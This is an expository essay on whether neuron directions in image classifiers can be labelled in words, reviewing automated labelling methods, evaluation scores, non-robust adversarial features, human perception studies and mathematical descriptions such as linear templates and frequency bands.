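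Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that detects a concept missing from the list will score badly. In AlexNet, an early classifier, human raters accepted the method's labels for 71% of the interpretable units in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where the list had too few suitable words for colours and textures. The researchers also rotated the last layer's 256 units into 256 random new directions, which preserves everything the rest of the network can use, and the number of distinct concepts that matched a direction fell by 80%. So a layer can be just as useful to the network when few of its directions match a word on the list.

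Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the list with free captions. They collected the 15 top picture regions for each of 20,000 units and had three people describe what each set had in common. From these 60,000 descriptions they trained one model to estimate p(d|E), the probability that a person would describe the set of regions E with the words d, and another to estimate p(d), the probability that a person would use those words for any unit at all. Their method, MILAN, searches for the description that maximises

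log p(d|E) − 0.2·log p(d).

The second term favours specific phrases over phrases people use for everything. MILAN can produce descriptions nobody listed in advance, such as "splashes of water", but its output is limited to what people would plausibly write when they look at pictures. When the concept was unfamiliar, it sometimes defaulted to phrases like "similar color patterns", and it once described brass instruments as noodle dishes.

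*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels each unit with a word from a list and needs no descriptions of units to do so. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to score how well each picture matches each word. The label is the word whose scores across the pictures are most similar to the unit's activations. The method can label five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. Anyone can change the list, which by default contains the 20,000 most common English words.

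The labels depend heavily on the choice of list. For output units, which have a known class name, the average similarity between label and class name was 0.79 with the common words and 0.99 with a list of the class names themselves. CLIP could not match a label such as "high-frequency pattern 17" to the right pictures even if a researcher added it to the list, because CLIP learned to match text with pictures from captions.

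### Agents that run experiments

A description of the top pictures is only a hypothesis, and later systems test it before settling on a label. MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues presented in 2024, is a language model with tools for selecting, generating and editing pictures. It designs an experiment, runs it on the unit and revises its description. *AnyBottle* (2026) considers this too resource-intensive for a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of thousands of entries but practical for a handful. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with GPT-4o and had to repeat the experiment for about 30 units that got no description the first time. Openly available vision-language models worked poorly in GPT-4o's place, partly because they failed to write code that would run.

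*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) adds a check on the conclusions of its agent, SAIA. If SAIA hypothesises that a classifier recognises vases by the flowers in them, an image generator produces vases with and without flowers. If the classifier's scores for the two groups do not differ enough, SAIA starts another round of experiments. SAIA found, for example, that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds.

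This comes close to the separation test, because the vase stays and only the flowers change. However, SAIA can vary only what it can request in words. Its six tools are for scoring a picture, retrieving top pictures, generating, editing, summarising and displaying. None of them alters pixels by following a gradient, so SAIA has no direct way to remove only a brittle signal from a photograph of a vase.

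*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method that does well without such an agent. A language model proposes a concept, and the method generates five pictures of it and records the unit's average activation. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose a better concept. For one unit, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting" within ten rounds. The search starts from the class names of ImageNet, but for a quarter of the units the best label was a phrase that the language model had added.

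A rival method that adjusts its prompts by gradient often reached higher activations than LINE. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to uninterpretable visual noise, which LINE avoids by searching only over descriptions. Like the constraints on feature visualization, this may exclude signals that the network uses. (The comparison used an adversarially trained network, which makes this less likely there than in an ordinary one.)

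### How a brittle signal gets the label "dog"

Suppose a direction responds to a brittle signal that accompanies dogs in photographs, and not to the visible dogs. The photographs that activate it most will still show dogs, so a person labeling them will write "dog". MILAN, which imitates human labels, will probably produce the same label. CLIP-Dissect will also link the direction to "dog", because the direction is active on the same pictures that match that word.

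Network Dissection also compares positions within the picture, but it can still match a direction to "dog" when the activations don't follow the dog's position. In an invented example, 1% of the pictures contain dogs, dogs cover 30% of the area of those pictures, and the direction's strongest activations all fall at random positions in them. The activations make up 0.5% of the total area and the dogs 0.3%. About 30% of the activations land on a dog by chance, so the shared area is 0.15% and the combined area is 0.65%. The IoU is therefore 0.23, almost six times the threshold.

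An agent would generate new images of dogs. If they all carried the signal, the experiment would confirm the wrong label. If only some did, the agent would look for a visible difference between the images that activate the direction and those that don't, and might settle on something like "dogs in soft light".

The label also scores well on new photographs. In an invented example, 50 of 100 natural photographs show dogs, and the direction is active on 47 of those 50 and on 2 of the other 50. The label "dog" then correctly predicts whether the direction is active for 47 + 48 = 95 photographs, and the correlation between the label and the activity is 0.90.

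### What the scores can catch

A label's high score can be misleading, even when the label describes a signal people perceive easily. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The original score was the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the description. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. On average, only 64% of the test cases that fitted a description activated its neuron (the precision), and only 50% of the cases that activated the neuron fitted the description (the recall). Within this group, a higher score did not mean a more accurate description. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions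 implied.

The original score used only ten text excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. A neuron might activate on "2000" but be described as "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that the five random excerpts include one that would expose the mistake.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores by damaging correct labels, which should make a reliable score fall. The missing-labels test imitates a label that is too specific by removing the concept from a random half of the inputs that contained it. The extra-labels test imitates a label that is too general by adding the concept to random inputs until twice as many have it.

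Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Researchers who ask raters whether the top pictures fit a label are measuring recall, which never fell in the extra-labels test. For example, "animal" gets perfect recall for a unit that responds only to pets. Correlation fell for more than 99% of units in both tests, but when half the inputs came from the top activations, it fell for only 60% in the extra-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why the descriptions in Huang and colleagues' study had scored so well.

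Another way to test a label is to generate pictures from it. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) did this and calculated the chance that one of these pictures activates the unit more than a random control photograph does. This chance is called the AUC, and guessing gives 0.5. For output units, the correct class names scored 0.98 to 0.99. For units in the second-to-last layer of six networks, CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged between 0.78 and 0.95, and MILAN's between 0.44 and 0.65. All the methods did worse in lower layers, where units tend to respond to simpler patterns that are hard to put into words.

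In a comparison by Zaigrajew and colleagues, LINE averaged 0.95 on this benchmark and CLIP-Dissect 0.84. But AUC calculated this way often fails the missing-labels test, because generated images of black dogs activate a unit for dogs just as well as generated images of dogs of every colour. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also measured how closely each unit's activations on ordinary photographs correlate with a CLIP-like model's scores for how well the label fits each photograph. LINE had the highest average correlation, but it was only about 0.05, if the scale factor in their table has its usual meaning. The scoring model may be partly responsible for the low correlation. Even so, a label can evidently score well on a benchmark and still be a poor guide to how the unit behaves on most photographs.

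None of these scores would reliably expose the false label "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all existing scores have the form s(a, c), where a lists the unit's activations on a set of inputs and c lists how strongly the concept is present in each input. If every dog photograph in the set carries the brittle signal and no other photograph does, "dog" and "brittle dog signal" have the same c. Every score of this form must then give both labels the same value, so distinguishing them requires photographs in which a dog or the signal appears without the other.

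Oikarinen and colleagues treat a spurious correlation as a label that is too general, since some inputs contain the concept without activating the unit. Dogs without the signal are such inputs, but the test set must include enough of them to reveal the problem. In CoSy, the label would get a low score if the generated dogs lacked the signal. They might carry it, though, since Kopf and colleagues found that output units respond about as strongly to generated pictures as to photographs. A low score could also mean that the generated dogs were poor, rather than that the label was wrong.

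### Pictures in which the signal and the animal disagree

Another 100 pictures complete the invented example. Fifty show dogs but carry the brittle signal for another animal, and fifty show other animals but carry the signal for dogs. Suppose the direction is active on 5 of the visible dogs and 45 of the other animals. The label "dog" is now right for only 10 pictures, the 5 dogs on which the direction is active and the 5 other animals on which it is inactive, and its correlation with the activity is −0.80. A label that named the signal would be right for 90.

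The researcher has to report this result separately. If the 100 pictures were mixed with 10,000 natural photographs on which the label is right 95% of the time, the label would still be right 94% of the time overall, and the correlation would fall only from 0.90 to 0.88.

The results for the two groups of fifty also need to be reported separately. A direction that requires both the visible dog and the signal would be inactive on all 100 pictures, and one that responds to either would be active on all 100. The label would be right for 50 pictures in both cases, so a combined score could not distinguish them.

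The attack from the relabelling experiment can produce such pictures. The researcher alters photographs of cats until a classifier classifies them as dogs, and vice versa. The researcher then feeds the altered pictures to the network under study and records the direction's value.

The classifier that guides the attack should be a different network from the one under study, and the attack should not aim at the direction's own activation. Otherwise the attack might only produce adversarial bugs like those of Crawford and colleagues. Random changes of the same size are a useful control, since they should hardly affect the direction. Because attacks can exaggerate a signal, it would also be sensible to shrink the changes until the altered cats activate the direction about as much as ordinary dogs do.

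A low score in this test is strong evidence against the label "dog". A high score is weaker evidence for it, because the attack adds only the brittle signals that the guiding classifier uses, and these may not include the one that drives the direction.

Editing the labelled object out of a photograph is not an adequate test of the label, because the image model that redraws the pixels may erase an invisible signal along with the visible object. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried this on photographs of places. When the image model removed a volcano or a steam train, the activation of the corresponding unit fell almost to zero, which is good evidence that something in the edited region matters. They also note that the image model sometimes adds artefacts or fails to remove the object.

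### Could a describing model report the signal?

Even if people cannot see the signal, some of the neural networks that now write descriptions may well detect it. Whether they can put it into words depends on what language they learned to produce in training.

People write captions in response to the visible content v, not the invisible signal s, so once v is given, the signal does not change the probability of a caption d: p(d|v, s) = p(d|v). A model that predicted human captions perfectly would therefore ignore the signal whenever the visible content was clear. An imperfect model may use the signal as extra evidence about the content, because the two occur together in its training photographs. If a signal often appeared with dogs, for example, the model would respond to it by writing "dog". Predicting human captions would not lead either model to mention the signal as something separate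 from the dog.

This can also spoil the disagreement test. Suppose a model such as CLIP is used to classify the 100 altered pictures, and the brittle signals mislead it every time. It would classify the altered cats as dogs and the altered dogs as something else, so the label "dog" would appear to be right for 90 pictures instead of 10. Perturbations that mislead one network often mislead others, so CLIP is quite likely to get at least some of the pictures wrong. The simplest precaution is to use the label that each photograph had before the attack.

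For a model to learn to output a word for a signal that humans cannot perceive, its training text would have to vary with the signal while the visible content stayed the same. A researcher could add a known signal to half of a set of photographs and train the model to output an invented word when the signal is present. This would probably work for signals that networks can detect, but the researcher must already have the signal to add it. Ordinary captions may also provide this training for a few signals, for instance when they include the name of the camera.

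An agent that can write its own code could also compare the pixel values of high-scoring and low-scoring photographs statistically, without looking at them as pictures. In the running example, averaging 10,000 pictures from the positive class would recover nearly every sign. Real photographs vary in far more complicated ways, so the comparison would be much harder, and the agent still could not put the resulting list of numbers into ordinary words.

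## The argument that some directions cannot be named

When a direction responds to a brittle signal, the usual labelling methods either suppress the signal or name something visible that accompanies it. Better methods might solve this, but some of these signals may be impossible to label with any word. The argument for this has three premises.

1. The signal is separate from every pattern that people see in the picture.
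2. People cannot perceive the signal, even with training or with aids such as higher contrast.
3. A word gets its meaning from cases that its users can recognise.

If all three premises are true, no word can label a direction that responds only to that signal. The argument fails if any one of them is false. If the signal were part of a cat's whiskers, "whiskers" would be a reasonable first label. If people could learn to see the signal, they could invent a word for it and teach it by pointing at examples. If words could get their meaning in some other way, people could name the direction without seeing the signal.

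### What Ilyas and colleagues claim

Ilyas and colleagues make a weaker claim than the one in this argument. They point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature, so an explanation limited to visible features leaves out part of what the classifier does. They conclude that explanations both meaningful to people and faithful to the model "cannot be pursued independently from the training of the models themselves".

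This argument applies to models that rely on non-robust features, and it suggests training them differently. Adversarial training can stop a model from using a signal, which makes the model easier to explain, but the signal is still in the photographs and is no easier to name.

The claim also concerns what an explanation means to people, which is separate from whether a label exists. A faithful explanation could accurately label every non-robust direction and still mean little to its readers, for instance if the labels were long formulas. Ilyas and colleagues could therefore be right even if every direction had a name.

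### Brittle signals that belong to visible patterns

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested whether non-robust features are separate from what people see. They sorted features into three types by the patterns that drive them.

- Type A features are robust and respond to patterns that people recognise, such as a dog.
- Type B features are non-robust and respond to small, highly predictive patterns that look meaningless on their own but are entangled with recognisable ones. Springer and colleagues give a dog's nose and a cat's whiskers as illustrations.
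- Type C features are non-robust and respond to artefacts of the data set that are independent of the robust features.

The sign pattern in the running example is purely Type C, and the argument that some directions cannot be named holds only for Type C signals.

Springer and colleagues checked whether networks learn Type B features by training them on brittle signals and testing them on visible ones. They made the training pictures with the relabelling method of Ilyas and colleagues, which adds the brittle signal for one class to pictures of another. For the test pictures, they altered random photographs to match labelled ones in the last hidden layer of a robust model, so that only robust features should predict the label. A network that had learned only Type C features should classify these test pictures no better than chance.

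On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, a network trained with random targets got 21.4% to 23.4% of these test pictures right, depending on how robust the model used to build them was. Leaked robust features could explain some of that. With fixed targets, where the visible content indicates the wrong class, a network without Type B features should score below 10%, and the actual scores were 11.1% to 14.3%. The margin is small, though it exceeds the sampling error for 10,000 test pictures, which is about 0.3 points. (Training the same network again from a different random start might change the scores by more than that.)

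Springer and colleagues got higher scores on ImageNet-9, a set of small photographs in nine animal groups, than on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 result is more reliable. The fixed-target network scored 21.8% to 24.4% on ImageNet-9, where guessing gives 11.1%. Restricted ImageNet uses the same nine groups, and dogs make up more than half of its categories. If the class sizes in ImageNet-9 are just as uneven, a network could score about 23% by answering "dog" a third of the time and guessing otherwise.

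The same experiments provide evidence that some brittle signals can occur without a visible pattern, even if drawing the pattern tends to produce some of them too. Springer and colleagues also built CIFAR-10 test pictures with an ordinary model instead of the robust one. A robust classifier got 9.93% of these right, about what guessing would achieve, but the networks trained on relabelled pictures scored 38.8% with random targets and 31.8% with fixed ones.

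Judging by a rough comparison, perhaps a third of what the random-target network learned is tied to visible patterns. The network scored 37 points above chance on ordinary test photographs, and 11 to 13 points above chance on pictures altered to keep only robust features. The true share may be higher, since an ordinary classifier also did worse on the altered pictures, falling from 94.1% to between 56.3% and 79.9%.

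Springer and colleagues suggest that non-robust features may be more interpretable than they appear in adversarial perturbations. That is plausible for Type B, but their experiment measures accuracy and does not identify any of the patterns. Someone who knew that a direction's signal always accompanies a dog's nose would have a better label than "dog". They would still need pictures of noses without the signal to check whether "nose" passes the separation test.

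Another reason to doubt that the signals are separate is that the definition of a non-robust feature also covers Goh's mixtures of furriness and a useless, brittle feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. The right label for such a copy of furriness would be "fur", with a warning that the measurement is fragile.

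### Perturbations with no signal behind them

The argument assumes that there is a signal to name, but adversarial bugs, which fool one network and no others, carry none. Nakkiran, who devised the method for constructing them, starts from a picture x, a network f to fool and a target answer t. He adds ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀, trained from different random starts, and looks for a nearby picture x′ that minimises

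L(f, x′, t) + average of L(f_i, x′, y),

where L is the loss and y is the correct label. The second term favours changes that leave the other networks' answers correct. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel, these perturbations fooled f 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For an ordinary attack, the second figure was 52.1%.

He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. A new network trained on ordinary perturbations gave the true label for 23.7% of clean test pictures. A network trained on his perturbations gave the true label for only 2.5%, and for 75.9% it gave the wrong label that had been paired with the same kind of visible content in training. This second network had learned from what people see in the pictures and had learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

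Nakkiran also built a task in which the data contain no brittle signal. The pictures are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was also robust after one pass through the training data. Once it had memorised nearly all of the 10,000 examples, including those with wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel altered its answer on almost every test picture. The only signal in these pictures is brightness, which has a name, and the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

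If a direction changes only under perturbations like these, its lack of a name is not evidence of a limit in language or eyesight. The same is true if the direction is a by-product of overlap between ordinary features, because a list of those features would describe it.

The shortcuts that Li, Wang and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* are an intermediate case. They exist in the data, so there is something to name, but a name would be useful mainly for describing classifiers trained with labels. That may be one reason people have never needed one.

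### Guessing the network's answer and recognising the signal

Several groups have tested whether people can make sense of adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* used mostly "fooling images", synthetic patterns that a network confidently classifies as familiar objects. In one experiment, people saw each of 48 patterns with the network's label and a random alternative, and chose the network's label 74% of the time. In another, they chose from all 48 labels, and 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

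The 88% figure exaggerates the agreement because it includes anyone who matched the network on as few as two of the 48 patterns. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* calculates that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing by this method. On average, participants chose the network's label for only 10.1% of the patterns, compared with 2.1% by chance. Across two versions of the experiment, none of the 335 participants matched the network on even half of the patterns.

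A simple correction helps separate recognition from guessing. Suppose a person recognises a share r of the pictures and guesses at random on the rest. If a random guess is right with probability c, the person agrees with the network on a share r + (1 − r)c of the pictures. Setting this equal to the observed agreement in the test with 48 labels gives r = 8%. This probably overestimates recognition, because people can also rule out implausible labels without recognising anything.

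The follow-up study tested this by making the wrong labels plausible. A pattern with a glowing orange curve, which the network had classified as a volcano, now came with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. Agreement was 28.5%, compared with 25% expected by chance. It was 49.8% when the same ten patterns came with random alternatives.

But these patterns are easy to see, so the results concern what people recognise, not what is too faint for them to see. Pictures that look like television static are a harder test. In the original study, people chose which of eight such pictures best matched a label, and they were right 29.0% of the time (12.5% by chance). They also improved over the eight trials. Training may have helped, but they could also have improved partly by ruling out pictures they had already matched, because the same eight stayed available throughout. The follow-up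 study generated new static and found agreement at chance, with no single picture reliably above it.

Experiments with small changes to photographs come closest to the definition of a non-robust feature. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues chose changes that fool many networks and adapted the networks' input to resemble the early stages of human vision. People who saw the pictures for about 70 milliseconds chose the wrong class more often, although their accuracy fell by less than 10%, according to the follow-up study on fooling images.

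Veerabadran and colleagues first ran a similar test with 38 people. Perturbations of up to 32 brightness steps raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points more than the same perturbations did when turned upside down. Changes of that size might have hidden important parts of the picture, so in later experiments they used 2 to 16 steps and gave people unlimited time.

In the most informative of these, 389 people saw two copies of a photograph of, for example, an omelette. One copy was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People judged which copy looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Their answers to both questions leaned towards the network's, so they weren't just choosing the more distorted copy. With changes of only two steps, they agreed with the network 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to create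 the perturbations matched it 85.3% of the time.

| Task | Agreement | By chance | Recognised, if the rest is guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling pattern, two labels | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Fooling pattern, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Fooling pattern, four plausible labels | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |
| Original static, eight pictures | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| New static, three pictures | about 33% | 33% | about 0% |
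| Photograph changed by two steps, people | 52% | 50% | 4% |
| Photograph changed by two steps, another network | 85.3% | 50% | 71% |

The 52% is reliable evidence that such perturbations affect people, but it doesn't show that anyone can pick out the signal. A person who is right 52% of the time cannot use a word for the signal to sort pictures. In principle a crowd could, because if about 1,700 people judged the same pair independently, each with a 52% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. But the 52% is an average over many pictures, and the majority would usually be wrong about any picture that biases people the wrong way.

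People may also be responding to visible patterns in a perturbation, such as edges. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from two kinds of network and found that people more often chose those from self-attention networks, which contained more edge-like structure. This preference was weakly correlated with edge strength (0.16). If edges explain much of the effect, these experiments are better evidence about Type B signals than about Type C.

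The experiments don't show whether people could perceive such signals with training or aids, because none of them gave people feedback on one particular signal over many sessions or used a display that isolated it. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* attributes the difficulty with the smallest perturbations to the limits of eyes and screens, since some changes are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. Higher contrast would solve that problem. According to the follow-up study, however, networks also rely on features that people can see but ignore, and higher contrast would not help with those.

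A display aid can do more than raise contrast, though. In the running example, software could multiply each pixel by its sign in the pattern and average the picture into one grey patch. The patch would have an average brightness of +0.03 or −0.03, with noise of 0.01. After rescaling, it would look light for one class and dark for the other, and people could sort the pictures by eye with 99.9% accuracy. The claim that no aid could help people perceive this signal is therefore false, although whoever builds the aid must know the 10,000 signs.

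### New words for machine concepts

The remaining premise is that a word gets its meaning from cases its users can recognise. Ordinary language has plenty of exceptions. Nobody has heard ultrasound, but people use the word correctly because instruments can detect it. Someone or something does seem to need to recognise the cases, since a word that applied to no identifiable cases would be useless, but it doesn't have to be the person using the word.

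Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing words for concepts that machines have and people lack. Their main example comes from chess. Schut and others had extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to human players, and successfully taught them to four grandmasters, all world champions in some form of the game.

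The grandmasters could already see the whole chess position, however, and had to learn what to look for in it. Their result supports the idea that people can learn machine concepts, but it doesn't show that they can learn concepts built on a signal they can't perceive. Hewitt and colleagues themselves doubt that new words will help with everything. They argue that a successful new word must refer to something within reach of its users' present understanding, and they expect that people will remain unable to reason about adversarial examples. They also note that a new word can let people refer to a concept at once, while understanding it may take much longer or never happen.

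Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on language models. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. They added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only that word's embedding. Each training example contained a question, a request for an answer of the new kind, and an answer that showed what the word should mean. For seven simple concepts, such as flattery or very short answers, using the new word moved the model's behaviour on average 92% of the way from its usual answers to the training examples.

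Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what its new words meant. For a word trained to produce single-sentence answers, one synonym it gave was "lack". Asking the model for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym looks like a mistake. The word also worked on a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms. Another example is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering.

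The label "lack" is misleading to people. An English speaker who read it would expect answers about something missing and would not predict that they are short. The word passes the intervention test only because the model responds to it with short answers. Someone could learn from experience that "lack" produces brevity, but they would then be using "lack" as an odd name for the ordinary concept of a short answer. A describing model might similarly produce a word for a brittle image signal that has the right effect on other models but doesn't help people understand the signal.

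Short answers are easy to recognise, so "lack" is only a partial parallel. A closer one is a word that Hewitt and colleagues trained to mean "more probable according to Gemini". They counted an answer as a success if its average log-probability was at least 0.03 higher than a reference answer's, a difference a reader could hardly see. When they used this word, 67% of answers succeeded, compared with 28% when they gave the model five examples instead. So people can use a word to request a property they can't perceive.

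It is less certain that the word refers to that property alone. Asking for a short answer produced a more probable one 72% of the time, more often than asking for a probable answer did, so shortness could explain much of the success. A combined request separates the two better. When Hewitt and colleagues asked only for an answer with many numbers, 10% of the answers were more probable than the reference. When they asked for numbers and high probability together, 24% were, while the share of short answers stayed at about 4% to 5%. The word therefore seems to have some effect of its own, but a user would need Gemini to check any particular answer.

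Words that a model invents need similar checks before anyone treats them as names for concepts that people lack. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained a word for child-friendly answers and asked the model to describe such answers. It occasionally produced words that do not exist, such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that the model was trying to output the trained word and failed because it had never seen that word in an answer.

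All of these experiments used text, but they do show that a word can refer to something its human users cannot recognise, as long as a model or instrument can. A word that only a model can apply still doesn't tell people what to expect in a new case, so they have to ask the model each time.

### Nameless without instruments

Anyone can invent a name for a direction. For example, "glim" could mean whatever raises the value of direction 417 in some classifier. A researcher who can inspect that direction can also run the classifier on a picture and read off the value, so they can always use the classifier to identify cases of glim. This refutes the claim that some directions are nameless in principle. It also makes the lack of a suitable existing word a minor problem.

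However, "glim" is not yet a usable label, for the same reasons that a dictionary entry without a description isn't. The word also doesn't distinguish the signal from others that raise the same value, because its definition includes them all.

People could use the word "glim" much as they use "ultrasound" if they had an instrument that measured the signal in the picture independently of direction 417. The display aid for the running example is such an instrument, because it needs only the 10,000 signs and not the classifier.

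People may be able to name some brittle signals without an instrument, because these signals belong to visible patterns or are fragile measurements of them. For the others, the defensible claim is that people cannot name them without instruments. None of the studies above built such an instrument for a Type C signal in real photographs, and building one would require an exact description of the signal.

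## Mathematical descriptions in place of words

People can specify a signal exactly without a word for it, as with the list of 10,000 signs in the running example. If every brittle signal had such a description, the lack of a word would matter much less. Real networks don't come with a list of signs, so researchers have tried to describe these signals exactly using pixel templates, frequency bands and functions derived from the training process.

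### Linear templates

A linear template is a list of weights a, one for each pixel. Its value for a picture x is aᵀx, the sum of the pixel values after multiplying each by its weight. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, studied such templates because their robustness has an exact formula. He assumes that every pixel averages zero over the data, and divides the template's value by its standard deviation:

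f(x) = aᵀx / ‖a‖_Σ, where ‖a‖_Σ = √(aᵀΣa)

and Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels.

The robust usefulness of f is the average of y·f(x+δ) when an adversary picks the worst allowed change δ for each picture. Because f is linear, f(x+δ) equals f(x) + f(δ), so a given change shifts the value by the same amount in every picture. The adversary's best change always shifts it by the same distance away from the correct label, which gives

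robust usefulness = E[y·f(x)] − ε‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ.

The first term is the ordinary usefulness. In the second term, ε is the limit on the change to x, and ‖a‖_* (the dual norm) is the most that a change of size 1 can move aᵀx. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, ‖a‖_* is the sum of the weights' absolute values. If it applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, ‖a‖_* is the Euclidean length of a.

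In the running example, the weights are the 10,000 signs. The signed sum averages 300 on the correct side of zero, and its standard deviation over both classes is √(300² + 100²), or about 316. The usefulness is therefore 300/316 = 0.949. With ε = 0.06, the adversary can move the sum by 0.06 × 10,000 = 600, so the robust usefulness is (300 − 600)/316 = −0.949. Its sign depends only on whether the average shift is larger than the adversary's.

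Goh then looked for useful, non-robust templates in the CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs. He tested the singular vectors of the data, which are perpendicular patterns ordered by how much the photographs vary along them. High-frequency patterns were less robust than the others but also less useful. No single pattern was clearly both useful and non-robust, so Goh built such features by combining patterns in two ways.

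An ensemble adds many weak, brittle patterns. Goh discarded every pattern above a certain robustness, gave each remaining one the sign that made it correlate positively with the label, and added them. In the running example, which works the same way, a single pixel multiplied by its sign has a usefulness of 0.03 and loses 0.06 under attack. Adding all 10,000 pixels multiplies both figures by about 32, because the shifts and the adversary's changes accumulate while the noise partly cancels. Goh considers the ensemble closest in spirit to what Ilyas and colleagues meant by a non-robust feature.

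Goh's other construction mixes a robust, useful pattern such as fur with a brittle, useless one. Suppose a template for fur has a usefulness of 0.8 and loses 0.05 under attack, while an unrelated brittle template has a usefulness of zero and loses 5. An equal mixture of the two, rescaled to a standard deviation of one, has a usefulness of 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, and loses about 3.5 under attack. Its robust usefulness is about −3, so it counts as a useful non-robust feature.

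Goh says that succinctly defining the difference between mixtures and ensembles remains an open problem. In reply, Ilyas and colleagues ruled out mixtures as the explanation for their fixed-target result because the attack would flip only the brittle, useless part of a mixture. A network trained on these pictures would then associate fur with the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs.

The reply is convincing about the data set as a whole but doesn't help with an individual direction. A researcher could have the exact template for a direction without knowing that the direction is a mixture. They could split the template into parts and compute the usefulness of each, but any list of weights can be split in infinitely many ways, and the formula does not show which split is informative.

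Templates describe first-layer units exactly, up to the step that sets negative values to zero, but a direction in a deep layer is not a fixed weighted sum of pixels. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar expression for the last hidden layer, again a usefulness term minus a penalty, where the penalty depends on the fastest rate at which the activations can change with the pixels. Unlike the exact first-layer formula, this expression gives only a lower bound on robustness, and it assumes that the labels equal the model's output plus independent noise.

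### Frequency bands

A frequency band is a looser description. It specifies how fine the detail is that carries a signal but not the pattern itself.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on images reduced to their finest detail. This detail was nearly invisible until they rescaled the pixel values, yet the classifiers reached 50% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Classifiers given only the coarsest content, which looked like globs of colour, reached over 30%.

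In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 photographs into a coarse and a fine part and gave each part to an ordinary ResNet-18. They show eight photographs for which the network misclassifies the coarse part, which looks almost identical to the original, but correctly classifies the fine part, which is barely visible. Eight selected photographs can't show how common this is. When they split the photographs by a different mathematical method, they found far fewer such cases, which they take as evidence that the network is using more than random noise.

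Another of their experiments seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' result, but the two experiments tested their networks differently. Networks trained on fine detail alone got only 9% to 20% of the test photographs right, compared with 62% to 77% for networks trained on coarse content alone. These photographs were unfiltered, so they were full of coarse content that the fine-detail networks had not been trained on. Yin and colleagues filtered their test pictures as well as their training pictures. The low scores therefore don't show that fine detail lacks useful signals.

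Both groups judged what people can see by looking at the pictures themselves rather than by testing participants, so it is unclear whether the fine detail is only faint or also unrecognisable. If viewers could recognise objects in the pictures after Yin and colleagues rescaled them, some of these signals would have ordinary names.

"High-frequency" also describes only some non-robust features, because the definition of a non-robust feature limits the size of a change but not its frequency. For example, if the photographs of one class were always very slightly darker towards the corners, the pattern would be low-frequency, but a small change could erase it. The random signs in the running example spread their energy evenly over all frequencies, so no single frequency band describes them.

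Yin and colleagues similarly found that in real attacks, the perturbations that projected gradient descent produced for an ordinary network were spread about evenly across frequencies. These perturbations have a much larger share of fine detail than photographs, which are mostly coarse, but they also include many coarser changes. When they added single waves to pictures, the network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. They conclude that methods that only remove fine detail, such as JPEG compression, should not be expected to stop attacks.

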